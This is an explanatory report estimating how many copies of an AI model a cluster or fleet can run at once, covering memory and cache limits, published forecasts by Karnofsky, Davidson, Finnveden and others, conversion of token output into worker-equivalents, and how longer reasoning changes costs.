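Theoretical models of serving can give much higher counts. Epoch AI's estimate that a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 can produce 400,000 output tokens a second, with at least 35 for each user, implies up to 159 copies per chip. SemiAnalysis' measurements of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May, on the same type of rack, imply about four at 36 tokens a second. Kimi uses 32 billion parameters per token, compared with DeepSeek's 49 billion, and Epoch's estimate includes speculative decoding, but these differences explain only a factor of about three. The remaining factor of twelve probably arises partly because Epoch's model is too optimistic and partly because the tests were far below what a large provider can achieve.

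### When memory sets the limit

Each copy needs its own key-value cache, so memory sets a separate limit:

Memory limit = (total memory − memory for weights) / (cache per token × context length)

The number of copies that can run is the smaller of this and the corrected copy count.

For the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, the 2,000 training chips fill 250 servers. Each server has 440 GB of memory left after loading the weights, for a total of 110 terabytes. If computing speed were the only limit, the cluster could run 100,000 copies at 40 tokens a second, with 1.1 GB of memory for each copy. At 360 kilobytes per token, the cache size of Mistral Large 2, that is enough for about 3,000 tokens, or a few pages of text. With longer contexts, memory limits the number of copies. If low utilisation cuts the number to 25,000, memory becomes the limit at about 12,000 tokens.

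The result depends mostly on cache design, which has changed greatly. The table gives the invented cluster's memory limit at three cache sizes. The first two sizes come from Zhao and colleagues, and the third comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Cache per token | 10,000 tokens of context | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 516 kilobytes (Llama 3.1 405B) | 21,000 copies | 2,100 | 210 |
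| 70 kilobytes (DeepSeek-V3) | 157,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.89 kilobytes (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 12 million | 1.2 million | 124,000 |

With the largest cache, 100,000 copies would run out of memory at about 2,100 tokens each. With V3's cache, each copy could hold nearly 16,000 tokens, and with V4.1-Flash's, more than a million, which is the longest context that model accepts. DeepSeek shrank V4.1-Flash's cache partly by letting several layers share the same keys and values and by storing them in 4-bit numbers. The table leaves out the memory each copy needs for its most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the context.

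Filling the memory also limits speed, because most models read their whole cache for every token. An eight-chip H100 server takes 24 milliseconds to read its full 640 GB, so each copy can write at most 41 tokens a second when the memory is full. At 80 tokens a second, the server can read only 330 GB per step. The weights take up 200 GB of that, leaving 130 GB for caches instead of 440 GB. Doubling the speed cuts the number of copies by a factor of 3.4. Newer designs avoid some of this slowdown by reading only the parts of the cache that seem relevant.

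SemiAnalysis' comparison of two Nvidia racks shows how much memory capacity can affect throughput. A GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as a GB200 but 1.5 times the capacity and 1.5 times the 4-bit speed. At 27 tokens a second per user, the GB300 processed 2.83 times as many tokens as the GB200. SemiAnalysis attributes the extra gain to capacity. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro occupy about 800 GB, which left the GB200s too little room to process prompts in large batches. At 20 tokens a second per user or less, the GB300 processed only 1.2 to 1.3 times as many tokens.

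A copy waiting for something, such as a software test result, does not have to occupy the chips' own memory. Servers can store its cache on ordinary disks and reload it later, though *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* notes that disk capacity and transfer speed then also become constraints. A company can therefore have many more agents in progress than are generating text at any moment.

### How the count grows

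Under the Chinchilla rule, training tokens stay in proportion to parameters, so both rise with the square root of training compute. With 100 times the compute, the developer trains a model ten times as large on ten times as many tokens. If the run still takes 90 days, it needs 100 times as many chips. Each copy needs ten times as much compute to run, so the larger cluster can run ten times as many copies. In the worked example, the developer would train on 150 trillion tokens and could run 1.16 million copies at 50 tokens a second, before any corrections.

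Developers don't have to follow this rule. The number of copies doesn't grow if all the extra compute goes into a larger model, but it rises a hundredfold if all of it goes into more training text. Training compute alone is therefore a poor guide to the number of copies, as the four recent open models in the table show. The last column assumes that each training run took 90 days and that each copy works at 50 tokens a second, again without corrections.

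| Model | Training tokens | Active parameters | Training FLOP | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 114,000 |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 23.4 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 184,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 255,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 16 billion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 347,000 |

Beam took about as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, but its training cluster could run 1.6 times as many copies. V4.1-Flash took less than half as much training compute as V4-Pro, and its cluster could run a third more copies. The V4.1-Flash figure assumes that every training token used 16 billion parameters. The model uses only 8 billion when it reads a prompt, so copies that read a lot would need even less compute. From V3 to V4-Pro, training compute rose by a factor of 2.95 and training tokens by a factor of 2.2. If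 tokens had grown with the square root of compute, they would have risen by a factor of only 1.7.

The number of copies depends as much on the length of the training run as on the amount of text. A developer that spreads the same training over nine months instead of three needs a third as many chips, and those chips can run a third as many copies.

The number of copies that fit in memory should grow faster than the number the cluster's arithmetic can support, at least for a given context length. In a standard design, the cache grows with the number of layers times the width of the model. If a model becomes ten times larger while keeping its proportions, its cache grows by a factor of 4.6. A cluster with 100 times the memory could then hold about 22 times as many copies, while its arithmetic would support only ten times as many. Longer contexts could easily cancel this advantage.

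### Copies at once, copy-years and the whole fleet

The copy count is a rate of work, which lasts only as long as someone pays for the chips. Running the invented model's 100,000 copies for another 104 days, the length of the training run, would cost another $10 million. That buys 28,500 copy-years (one copy working without a break for a year) at about $350 each. At 10% utilisation, each copy-year costs $1,400.

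Copy-years do not depend on how long the training took:

Copy-years for the cost of the run = 3D / (r × seconds in a year)

A company that trains the same model in half the time, on twice as many chips, can run twice as many copies at once. The cost of the training run would still buy 28,500 copy-years, because it would pay for twice as many copies for half as long. The number of simultaneous copies is useful for estimating how much work could be done in the first week after a run. Copy-years are the better measure for comparing a training budget with the labour it could buy.

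A developer can also use chips outside its training cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, the invented company's annual spending of $120 million on R&D compute and inference pays for about 6,850 chips year-round. If the company stopped all other work, this whole fleet could run about 342,000 copies, more than three times as many as the training cluster could. OpenAI's training cluster may have been a similar share of its total compute in 2024. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5's training run is 63,000 H100s, and the company's average capacity that year was equivalent to about 275,000.

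DeepSeek switches chips from serving to research every night, so moving chips from one job to another can take less than a day. At the daytime peak, 2,224 chips were serving V3 and R1, slightly more than the 2,048 that had trained V3.

A developer can also rent more chips than it owns or used in training. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* points out that the cluster used for a small training run can run fewer copies, but more of the world's computing power is left over to run others. If a cheaply trained model turns out to be valuable, the number of copies in use could therefore well exceed the number its training cluster could run.

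## Published estimates of the number of copies

Between 2022 and 2024, at least six people estimated how many copies of an AI model could run at once. Their estimates range from 300,000 to about 300 million. They mostly used the same arithmetic but made different assumptions about the size of the training run, the speed of each copy and which chips to count.

### Several hundred million copies for a year

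Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the earliest of these estimates in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He wrote that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In a footnote, he puts training at 10³⁰ FLOP and running each copy at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough to run about 317 million copies for a year.

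The result is therefore a number of copy-years. If training took a year, the same chips could run 317 million copies at once.

Karnofsky took both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which bases its estimates on the computing power of the human brain. His figure for the computing power needed to run the AI is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training compute, which is for an AI that arrives around 2036, is 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

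The result depends on the gap between those two inputs, which is much wider than the Chinchilla rule would give. A language model trained on 10³⁰ FLOP under that rule would have 91 trillion parameters. At 10 tokens a second, each copy would need 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 18 times Karnofsky's figure, and the training compute would be enough to run only 17 million copies for a year.

### GPT-4 and its successors

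The best-known figures come from Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In a 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that had trained it. He expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. His written calculation for GPT-4 has three steps:

1. Training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, so the chips delivered 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
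2. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained on that much compute has 500 billion parameters, so each token takes 10¹² FLOP.
3. The chips can therefore process 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second.

In the interview Davidson gave the speed as 10 words a second, which is about 13 tokens and would lower the count to 225,000.

A public spreadsheet uses the same training run and speed but gives 424,000 simultaneous tasks. It uses 1.5 FLOP per parameter for a forward pass instead of 2. It also multiplies training compute by 1.5 to allow for tasks that take longer to learn, without changing the compute per parameter needed to run the model. Together, these two changes raise the count by a factor of √2, which accounts for the whole difference between the estimates.

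Later estimates of GPT-4's training run support the figure for that model fairly well. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 95 days, and with those inputs the method gives 306,000 copies. The model's size is less certain. If GPT-4 was a mixture of experts that used a tenth of a reported 1.76 trillion parameters for each token, the count would be about 730,000.

Davidson assumed that each later model would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text of the model before it, and would train for the same length of time. Each training run would then need a hundred times as many chips, and those chips could run ten times as many copies of the new model. At 40% utilisation, his GPT-4 run would need 7,500 H100s, the GPT-5 run 750,000 and the GPT-6 run 75 million.

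### A minimum for any model the world can train

In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Lukas Finnveden sought a lower bound on how many copies the world could run of any model it could train. Finnveden also worked at Open Philanthropy and helped with the spreadsheet. In 2023 the world's AI chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. He supposed that a quarter of them trained a single model for a year, at 50% utilisation and under the Chinchilla rule.

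The model would have 11 trillion parameters, and the same chips could process 23 million tokens a second, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second. One line of the calculation uses 16 trillion parameters, which would give 16 million tokens a second, but the published result matches 11 trillion. The estimate of 500,000 copies is a lower bound because the same chips could run more copies of any smaller model. Finnveden warned that a quarter was probably too high and that many chips lacked the memory for such a large model.

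The bound rises only with the square root of the world's computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports the world's total AI computing power for January 2026, which is roughly 1.5 × 10²² FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. With that figure, Finnveden's method gives 43 million tokens a second, or 870,000 copies. The number of training tokens per parameter matters more. Raising it from 20 to 600, which is close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure, would make the bound 5.5 times higher.

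### Three estimates from 2024

In April 2024 a pseudonymous writer, devrandom, estimated the count from measured output instead of FLOP. An H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens a second with Meta's Llama 3 70B, and Meta had trained that model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. The cluster could therefore generate 48 million tokens a second, enough for 1.6 million copies at 30 tokens a second or 1.2 million at 40. (Both counts circulate because the post at one stage mixed up the two speeds.)

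This estimate depends heavily on the size of the cluster. At 40% utilisation, 24,000 H100s could train a model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in about eight days. A cluster that took 90 days to train the same model would have about 2,000 chips and could run only 100,000 copies at 40 tokens a second. Memory is also a problem, since 1.6 million copies would have at most 1.2 GB each.

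Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the first human-level AI could run as perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents". He expected such a system by 2027 and based his estimate on the chips that companies would by then be using for inference, rather than on a training cluster. He assumed that a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute (1.7 a second, a sixth of Davidson's speed) and that the cost per token of the best models stays roughly flat, because efficiency gains cancel out the growth in model size. If training compute grows 10,000-fold over runs of equal length, a flat cost per token allows 10,000 times as many copies, compared with only 100 times as many under the Chinchilla rule.

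Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances of it". He said this number matched projected cluster sizes for about 2027. He expected each instance to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and said current models took perhaps 20 seconds to write a page. For a page of 500 words, that is 33 tokens a second. A model trained for 90 days would need about 86 trillion training tokens for the same hardware to run a million copies at that speed, compared with the 45 trillion used for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The 86 trillion figure does not correct for utilisation or for the text the copies read.

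The table converts each estimate to a speed of 50 tokens a second, on the simple assumption that doubling the speed halves the count.

| Estimate | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Copies at 50 tokens a second | Chips, in H100s | Which chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 300 million for a year | None given | – | 80 million | Training cluster |
| Finnveden, 2023 | 500,000 | 50 | 500,000 | 1 million | A quarter of the world's |
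| Public spreadsheet | 424,000 | 10 | 85,000 | 7,500 | Training cluster |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 300,000 | 10 | 60,000 | 7,500 | Training cluster |
| Davidson, GPT-5 | 3 million | 10 | 600,000 | 750,000 | Training cluster |
| Davidson, GPT-6 | 30 million | 10 | 6 million | 75 million | Training cluster |
| devrandom, 2024 | 1.6 million | 30 | 960,000 | 24,000 | Training cluster |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 100 million human-equivalents | 1.7 | 3.3 million | 1.4 million | Later inference fleet |
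| Amodei, 2024 | Millions | About 33 | 670,000 per million | 270,000 per million | Training cluster |

The chip numbers for Karnofsky, Davidson and the spreadsheet assume 40% utilisation. Those for Aschenbrenner and Amodei assume 123 tokens a second per chip, derived from Erdil's estimate that GPT-4 costs $4.53 per million tokens at $2 per chip-hour. When both estimates are converted to the same speed, Aschenbrenner's 100 million falls to about half of Davidson's figure for GPT-6.

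### From copies to workers

Converting copies into workers takes three more numbers:

Workers = copies × (copy's tokens per second / person's tokens per second) × (24 / hours a person works per day) × value per token

The value per token is the number of tokens of human thought that one model token replaces. If a model needs ten tokens where a person would need one, the value per token is 0.1.

Davidson estimates 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing 10 tokens a second. If a person thinks at reading speed, about 5.3 tokens a second, for eight hours a day, and a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought, the copies would do the work of 1.7 million people. If the model's tokens are worth a tenth as much, the copies would do the work of 170,000 people, and at a thousandth, the work of 1,700. These figures apply only to tasks that the model can do.

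Davidson's longer report on AI progress lists a tenfold speed advantage for AI over people, along with threefold for working around the clock and twofold for motivation. Dividing total tokens by human speed already accounts for the speed advantage, so multiplying the result by ten would count it twice. Speed also matters separately for work that must be done in sequence, because a hundred slow copies can't always finish such work as soon as one fast copy.

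Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), applies this kind of conversion to a real company. It estimates that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025, and checks the figure in two ways:

- OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, which could perform around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.
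- ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many tokens for developers' use, the total is 20 trillion.

How many workers this represents depends almost entirely on how many tokens replace a day of human work.

| Standard for one worker | Tokens in an eight-hour day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 52 words a minute | 33,000 | 570 million |
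| Aschenbrenner's inner monologue | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Reading, 238 words a minute | 152,000 | 125 million |
| Thinking, 380 words a minute | 243,000 | 78 million |
| Davidson's 10 tokens a second | 288,000 | 66 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |

The last row uses a measured value per token instead of an assumed one. The research group METR gave models software tasks and recorded how long people took to do the same work. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. Denain and colleagues combine this result with the thinking-speed estimate because the number of tokens needed varies with the task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than human thinking time would suggest. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000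 to about 300 million.

They also divide OpenAI's inference compute by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate for the human brain, and get only about 100,000 workers. (They describe this as 500 times smaller than their own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times larger. The factor of 500 fits a total of 50 million, and the article's abstract does speak of "tens of millions".)

Two other conversions give results near the low end of the range from METR's tasks. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed calculates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 480,000 chips running around the clock would replace 2.9 million people working eight-hour days. The calculation also relies on research into software tasks, so it is only partly independent of Epoch AI's.

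01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates the number of "AI workers" worldwide at 6.8 million. It assumes that each produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 a second, and that providers keep half their capacity spare for busy periods. One of its three methods calculates how many such workers about $90 billion in annual AI revenue could pay for. That method measures demand at current prices, whereas Epoch AI measures capacity, so both totals could be right even though Epoch AI's covers only one company.

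If Finnveden's lower bound holds, the world can always generate at least tens of millions of tokens per second with its best model, which is far more than one for each AI researcher. AI would therefore do more research than people well before its average token was worth a second of a researcher's thought. The first systems to overtake human researchers would be large numbers of mediocre copies that split up problems, think at length and discard most of their attempts. Finnveden notes that AI might instead take over one kind of task at a time, in which case an average value per token would not be very informative.

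### Which chips to count

Karnofsky, Davidson, devrandom and Amodei all start their estimates from the chips that trained the model. Critics argue that a company with a human-level AI would soon run it on many more chips, because it could sell the AI's work, outbid other customers for cloud computing and spend the income on still more chips. Karnofsky called the training cluster "just a starting point", and Cold Takes suggests that AIs able to earn money could soon number in the billions. If someone stole or leaked the weights, other people would also run copies on their own chips.

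Defenders of lower estimates argue that rival developers would compete for the same chips, long contracts tie up much of the supply, and a government might restrict the model to secure sites. Customers would also take time to start buying the AI's work. Competition is a weak reason to expect fewer copies overall, because if two companies with similar AIs bid for the same cloud capacity, the chips will run one AI or the other. The bidding therefore affects each company's share more than the total. Contracts and security rules could limit the number of copies for longer, although the contracts will eventually expire.

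The choice of base can change the estimate by a factor of more than 200. The table applies Epoch AI's median of 7 million workers per 480,000 H100-equivalents to four possible bases.

| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster that trained GPT-4.5, middle estimate | 63,000 | 0.9 million |
| OpenAI's inference chips, autumn 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million |
| All OpenAI's chips, autumn 2025 | 1.1 million | 16 million |
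| All AI chips in the world, January 2026 | 15 million | 220 million |

Counting the company's whole fleet instead of only the training cluster raises the estimated number of copies by a factor of 17, and the company needs no new contracts to use those chips. A company can reassign chips within a day, as DeepSeek does, so the whole fleet is a better basis for the estimate than the training cluster, even for the first week. The company might still keep some chips for research, which would lower the number of copies.

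Adding chips to the fleet takes longer. Anthropic's compute expense rose 77% in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that a company with strong demand can find more chips within months. But the number of chips probably grew by less than 77%, because short-term capacity is expensive. No developer has come close to renting most of the world's supply.

### The GPT-5 forecast and what happened

Davidson's forecast for GPT-5 underestimated how many copies OpenAI could run and greatly overestimated the chips and compute used in training.

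| | Davidson's forecast | Estimates for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Probably less than GPT-4.5's, itself put at 0.6 to 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Parameters used per token | 5 trillion | 50 billion to 300 billion |
| Chips running the model | 750,000 H100s (training cluster) | 480,000 H100-equivalents (inference fleet) |
| Tokens per second | 30 million | 220 million |
| Copies at 10 tokens a second | 3 million | 22 million |

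Davidson's forecast looks surprisingly accurate if only the chips in a training cluster are counted. Epoch AI's estimates imply that each H100-equivalent chip generated about 460 tokens a second when running GPT-5. At that rate, the 63,000 chips in the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training cluster could have run 2.9 million copies of GPT-5 at 10 tokens a second. Davidson assumed twelve times as many chips, but also a model so large that each chip would generate less than a tenth as many tokens, so the two errors almost cancel. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the cluster that trained GPT-5.

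All these counts would be lower if the 19 trillion tokens include prompts. Epoch AI treats them as generated tokens, but 4,000 tokens is long for an average chatbot answer. If only 39% of them were output, the same share as in DeepSeek's uncached tokens, the 22 million copies would fall to 8.5 million. At a more typical speed of 50 tokens a second, they would fall further, to 1.7 million.

Disclosed token volumes support the general scale of Epoch AI's estimate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* reports that OpenAI's service for developers was processing 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, or 8.6 trillion a day. That is about twice Epoch AI's assumption for this part of the total, but the figure covers all of OpenAI's models and probably includes input tokens.

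Aschenbrenner equates one human with 1.7 tokens a second, so 100 million human-equivalents need 14 trillion tokens a day. GPT-5 alone apparently passed that in 2025, two years before his predicted date, though OpenAI had clearly not added 100 million workers to the economy. His prediction was about systems able to do any remote job, so the token count tests only his assumption about capacity. For work that models can already do, the number of tokens they use per task is a better basis for estimating human-equivalents than the speed of human thought.

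Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's service for developers was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. That is 530 million tokens a second, compared with the 300 million implied by Davidson's forecast for GPT-6. If only 22% of Google's tokens were output, as at DeepSeek when cached input is included, the traffic would equal about 12 million copies, each producing 10 tokens a second. Some of that traffic also goes through models much smaller than Google's best. Davidson's 30 million copies are therefore within reach of the largest companies' fleets, but the training cluster he imagined would need 75 million H100s, five times the world's stock in January 2026.

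Chip counts may also understate how fast the number of copies is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. If the capacity of OpenAI's inference fleet had also grown 4.6-fold in the year from autumn 2025, and the fleet still ran GPT-5, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers would have risen to about 32 million.

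## How longer reasoning changes the ratio and the value of the weights

The number of workers a stock of chips can replace depends on how many tokens each job takes, and reasoning models and agents have increased the tokens used per job since late 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before it answers. An agent repeatedly runs programs and reads the results before deciding what to do next, sometimes for many hours. Neither changes the million-token ratio much, because each token still passes through the same weights. But a million tokens may now be enough to answer a thousand questions or only a small part of one.

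### One price per token, many prices per task

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) measures the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in one small model, Qwen-4B, with the same weights. Without reasoning, the model used an average of 1,943 tokens per question and got 53.0% right. With reasoning, it used 8,728 tokens and got 77.1% right. On average, each extra percentage point required about 281 more tokens per question.

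*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of thinking, found that token use rises roughly exponentially with question difficulty for essentially every model. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 the 30 problems of a 2026 mathematics competition, with the same settings each time. It solved them all at a median cost of $0.10 per problem, but the most expensive problem cost $1.99. Moon also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that the model with the lower token price cost more to use in about a third of 336 comparisons.

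Agents use far more tokens still. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software repair tasks. The average task took 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single question. Most were input tokens, because the agent sends the model the whole history of the job at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history after 100 steps is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has reread 9.9 million tokens along the way. At GPT-6 Astra's price for cached input, the rereading costs $9.90. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples it. (Bai and colleagues call this growth exponential, but with steps of equal length it is quadratic.)

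The costs below show how wide the range is for one model, GPT-6 Astra, at one set of token prices. The first three come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models. The others come from Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, which tested a pre-release version of the model on 68 conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, all unsolved as of August 2026. A solution had to be a proof that a computer could check.

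| Task | Cost | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Average test task, low reasoning effort | $0.82 | 1 |
| Average test task, maximum effort | $3.26 | 4 |
| Average programming task, maximum effort | $7.09 | 9 |
| Erdős problem 74, cheapest of six solutions | $47 | 57 |
| Erdős problem 74, most expensive of six | $271 | 330 |
| Erdős problem 1, more expensive of two | $1,384 | 1,700 |

The effort setting accounts for only a factor of four. Most of the range comes from how long the model works, which was 5 hours for the cheapest Erdős solution and 84 hours for the most expensive. On problem 74 alone, the cost varied almost sixfold between successful attempts.

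Spending more does not reliably improve the result. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same task four times, accuracy peaked at an intermediate cost, and in the expensive runs the agent often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. More reasoning can also reduce the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on unfamiliar puzzle games in the standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5% for $38,166 at low effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. Maximum effort probably cost less because a model that plans each move better needs fewer moves.

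### A hundred times the inference, a hundredth of the tasks

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a 2025 technical report for the research centre GovAI, Toby Ord considers what would happen if AI companies made most of their further progress this way. In his scenario, training compute stays at around the level of GPT-5, while the inference compute used to answer each request to the deployed model grows by a factor of 100. The chips that trained the model could then handle only 1% as many tasks at once, which would reduce Amodei's "millions" of instances to tens of thousands.

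Ord notes that one could instead picture the same number of copies, each working a hundred times more slowly. This description fits if copies are counted at a fixed token speed. The invented company's cluster still runs 100,000 copies at 40 tokens a second each, but a copy that took 25 seconds to produce a 1,000-token answer takes 42 minutes to produce a 100,000-token one. The number of copies would also fall if the longer texts filled the chips' memory.

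Using more inference makes each task more expensive. Ord argues that every tenfold increase in inference could make a human-level AI up to ten times as expensive to run, so the first such systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Safety researchers could then study them, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they had much effect on the economy. If ability came from training alone, the first human-level AI might instead cost much less to run than a person's wages. Its owner could then deploy it at a profit immediately and spend the profit on chips for more copies.

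The scenario relies on the trade-off between training and inference that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated. Ord reads their results as showing that using ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute, and that the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. That limit may be movable, since OpenAI showed o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

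The hundredfold loss depends on which model the reasoning model is compared with. Ord compares it with an equally capable model that gained its ability through training, but that model would usually be larger and need more compute per token. If 100 times the inference compute improves ability as much as 100 times the training compute, the Chinchilla rule makes the alternative ten times as large. On the same chips, it could do ten times as many tasks as the reasoning model. The factor of 100 applies only if the developer uses all the extra training compute to train on more text instead of training a larger model. However, if each model runs only on the cluster that trained it, the gap is much wider than Ord suggests. The larger model's cluster would have 100 times as many chips, so the model could do a thousand times as many tasks.

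A developer can also reserve heavy inference for the tasks that need it, as Ord points out. If one task in a hundred gets 100 times the usual compute, average compute per task only about doubles, and the same chips can do about half as many tasks.

### Comparing the cost with wages

On some tests, AI systems have already matched people but cost more. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of o3 cost $27 per puzzle in its cheaper mode, while a person would solve one for about $5. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% on the newer puzzle games for $18,817, using software suited to how it works. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. At those rates, $18,817 would have paid people to finish more than a thousand games, far more than the test contains.

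The hourly price of AI for skilled work is already low. Latent.Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, describes GPT-6 Astra as an AI engineer available for less than $6 an hour. The successful attempts on the Erdős problems cost between $9 and $22 per hour of work, well under a research mathematician's pay.

An hourly price leaves out the failures, though. In Adamczewski and Bloom's main test, with a limit of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or about $10,000 per solution. With further attempts, it solved five in all, for more than $220,000. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a much lower figure, about $2,000 in tokens for solutions to ten open problems. That figure uses a cheaper model's prices and may leave out unsolved problems.

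The comparison with wages is also premature for most jobs. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Many of the tasks that models can do are not worth the price of the best model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2. The period Ord describes, in which AI costs more than people, has therefore arrived for some puzzles, but nobody yet knows whether it will arrive for whole jobs.

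All these figures are also prices to customers. If a developer's gross margin is 85%, its cost is about a seventh of the price, so the developer, or anyone else with the weights and enough chips, may still find it worthwhile to run a task that is too expensive for a customer.

### When inference is part of training

The consequences are different if a company spends the extra inference before it releases the model. It can have a reasoning model write many proofs or programs, test them automatically, and train the next model on the best ones. For subjects without a clear right answer, Ord suggests a model could write essays, edit them heavily, and keep only the most original and accurate.

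When a model is trained on its own answers, much of the computation that looks like inference is part of making the model. If a model writes 100 practice answers of equal length and trains on ten of them, writing takes 77% of the operations. If the chips run at 10% of their peak speed during writing and 40% during training, writing takes 93% of the chip time. Some of the disputed $2 billion in OpenAI's 2024 spending may be work of this kind that was billed as inference.

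Training now involves a significant amount of inference. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. Researchers' use of finished models as assistants also counts as R&D. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

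Sorting by purpose leaves some cases unresolved. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the training compute of a larger model that generated its training data. If the developer also sold the larger model, that model's training cost is shared between two products, and how to divide it is a matter of convention.

Training on the results of long reasoning can also make later models cheap to run. The developer uses extra inference to get better answers from a model, then trains a new model to give those answers directly, a step called distillation. The developer can then repeat the cycle with the new model. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) was trained this way, starting with an untrained network. In each round, the network played 25,000 games against itself, examining thousands of continuations before each move, and was then trained to predict the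 moves this search had chosen. It completed about 1,160 rounds, or 29 million games, in 40 days.

With search, the final version had a rating of 5,185, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without any search, the same network reached 3,055, which is professional strength. Training had built enough of the benefit of search into the network to produce a professional-level player that needed very little compute to run, but the other 2,130 points still depended on search during inference. On this rating scale, a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost.

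A complete transfer would raise the lifetime ratio of training cost to inference cost. Suppose the invented model gives answers of 100,000 tokens, at 2.8 cents each. At 200 billion tokens a day, it gives 2 million answers. The company generates another 10 million answers as training material, for $280,000, and spends about $8,000 training a new version to reach the same conclusions in 1,000 tokens. Each answer now costs a hundredth as much, so the company recovers the $288,000 in about five days. Over 540 days, the inference bill falls from $30 million to $300,000, and the ratio of training to inference rises from 1:3 to about 34:1. Customers would probably ask more questions at the lower price, which would bring the ratio back down.

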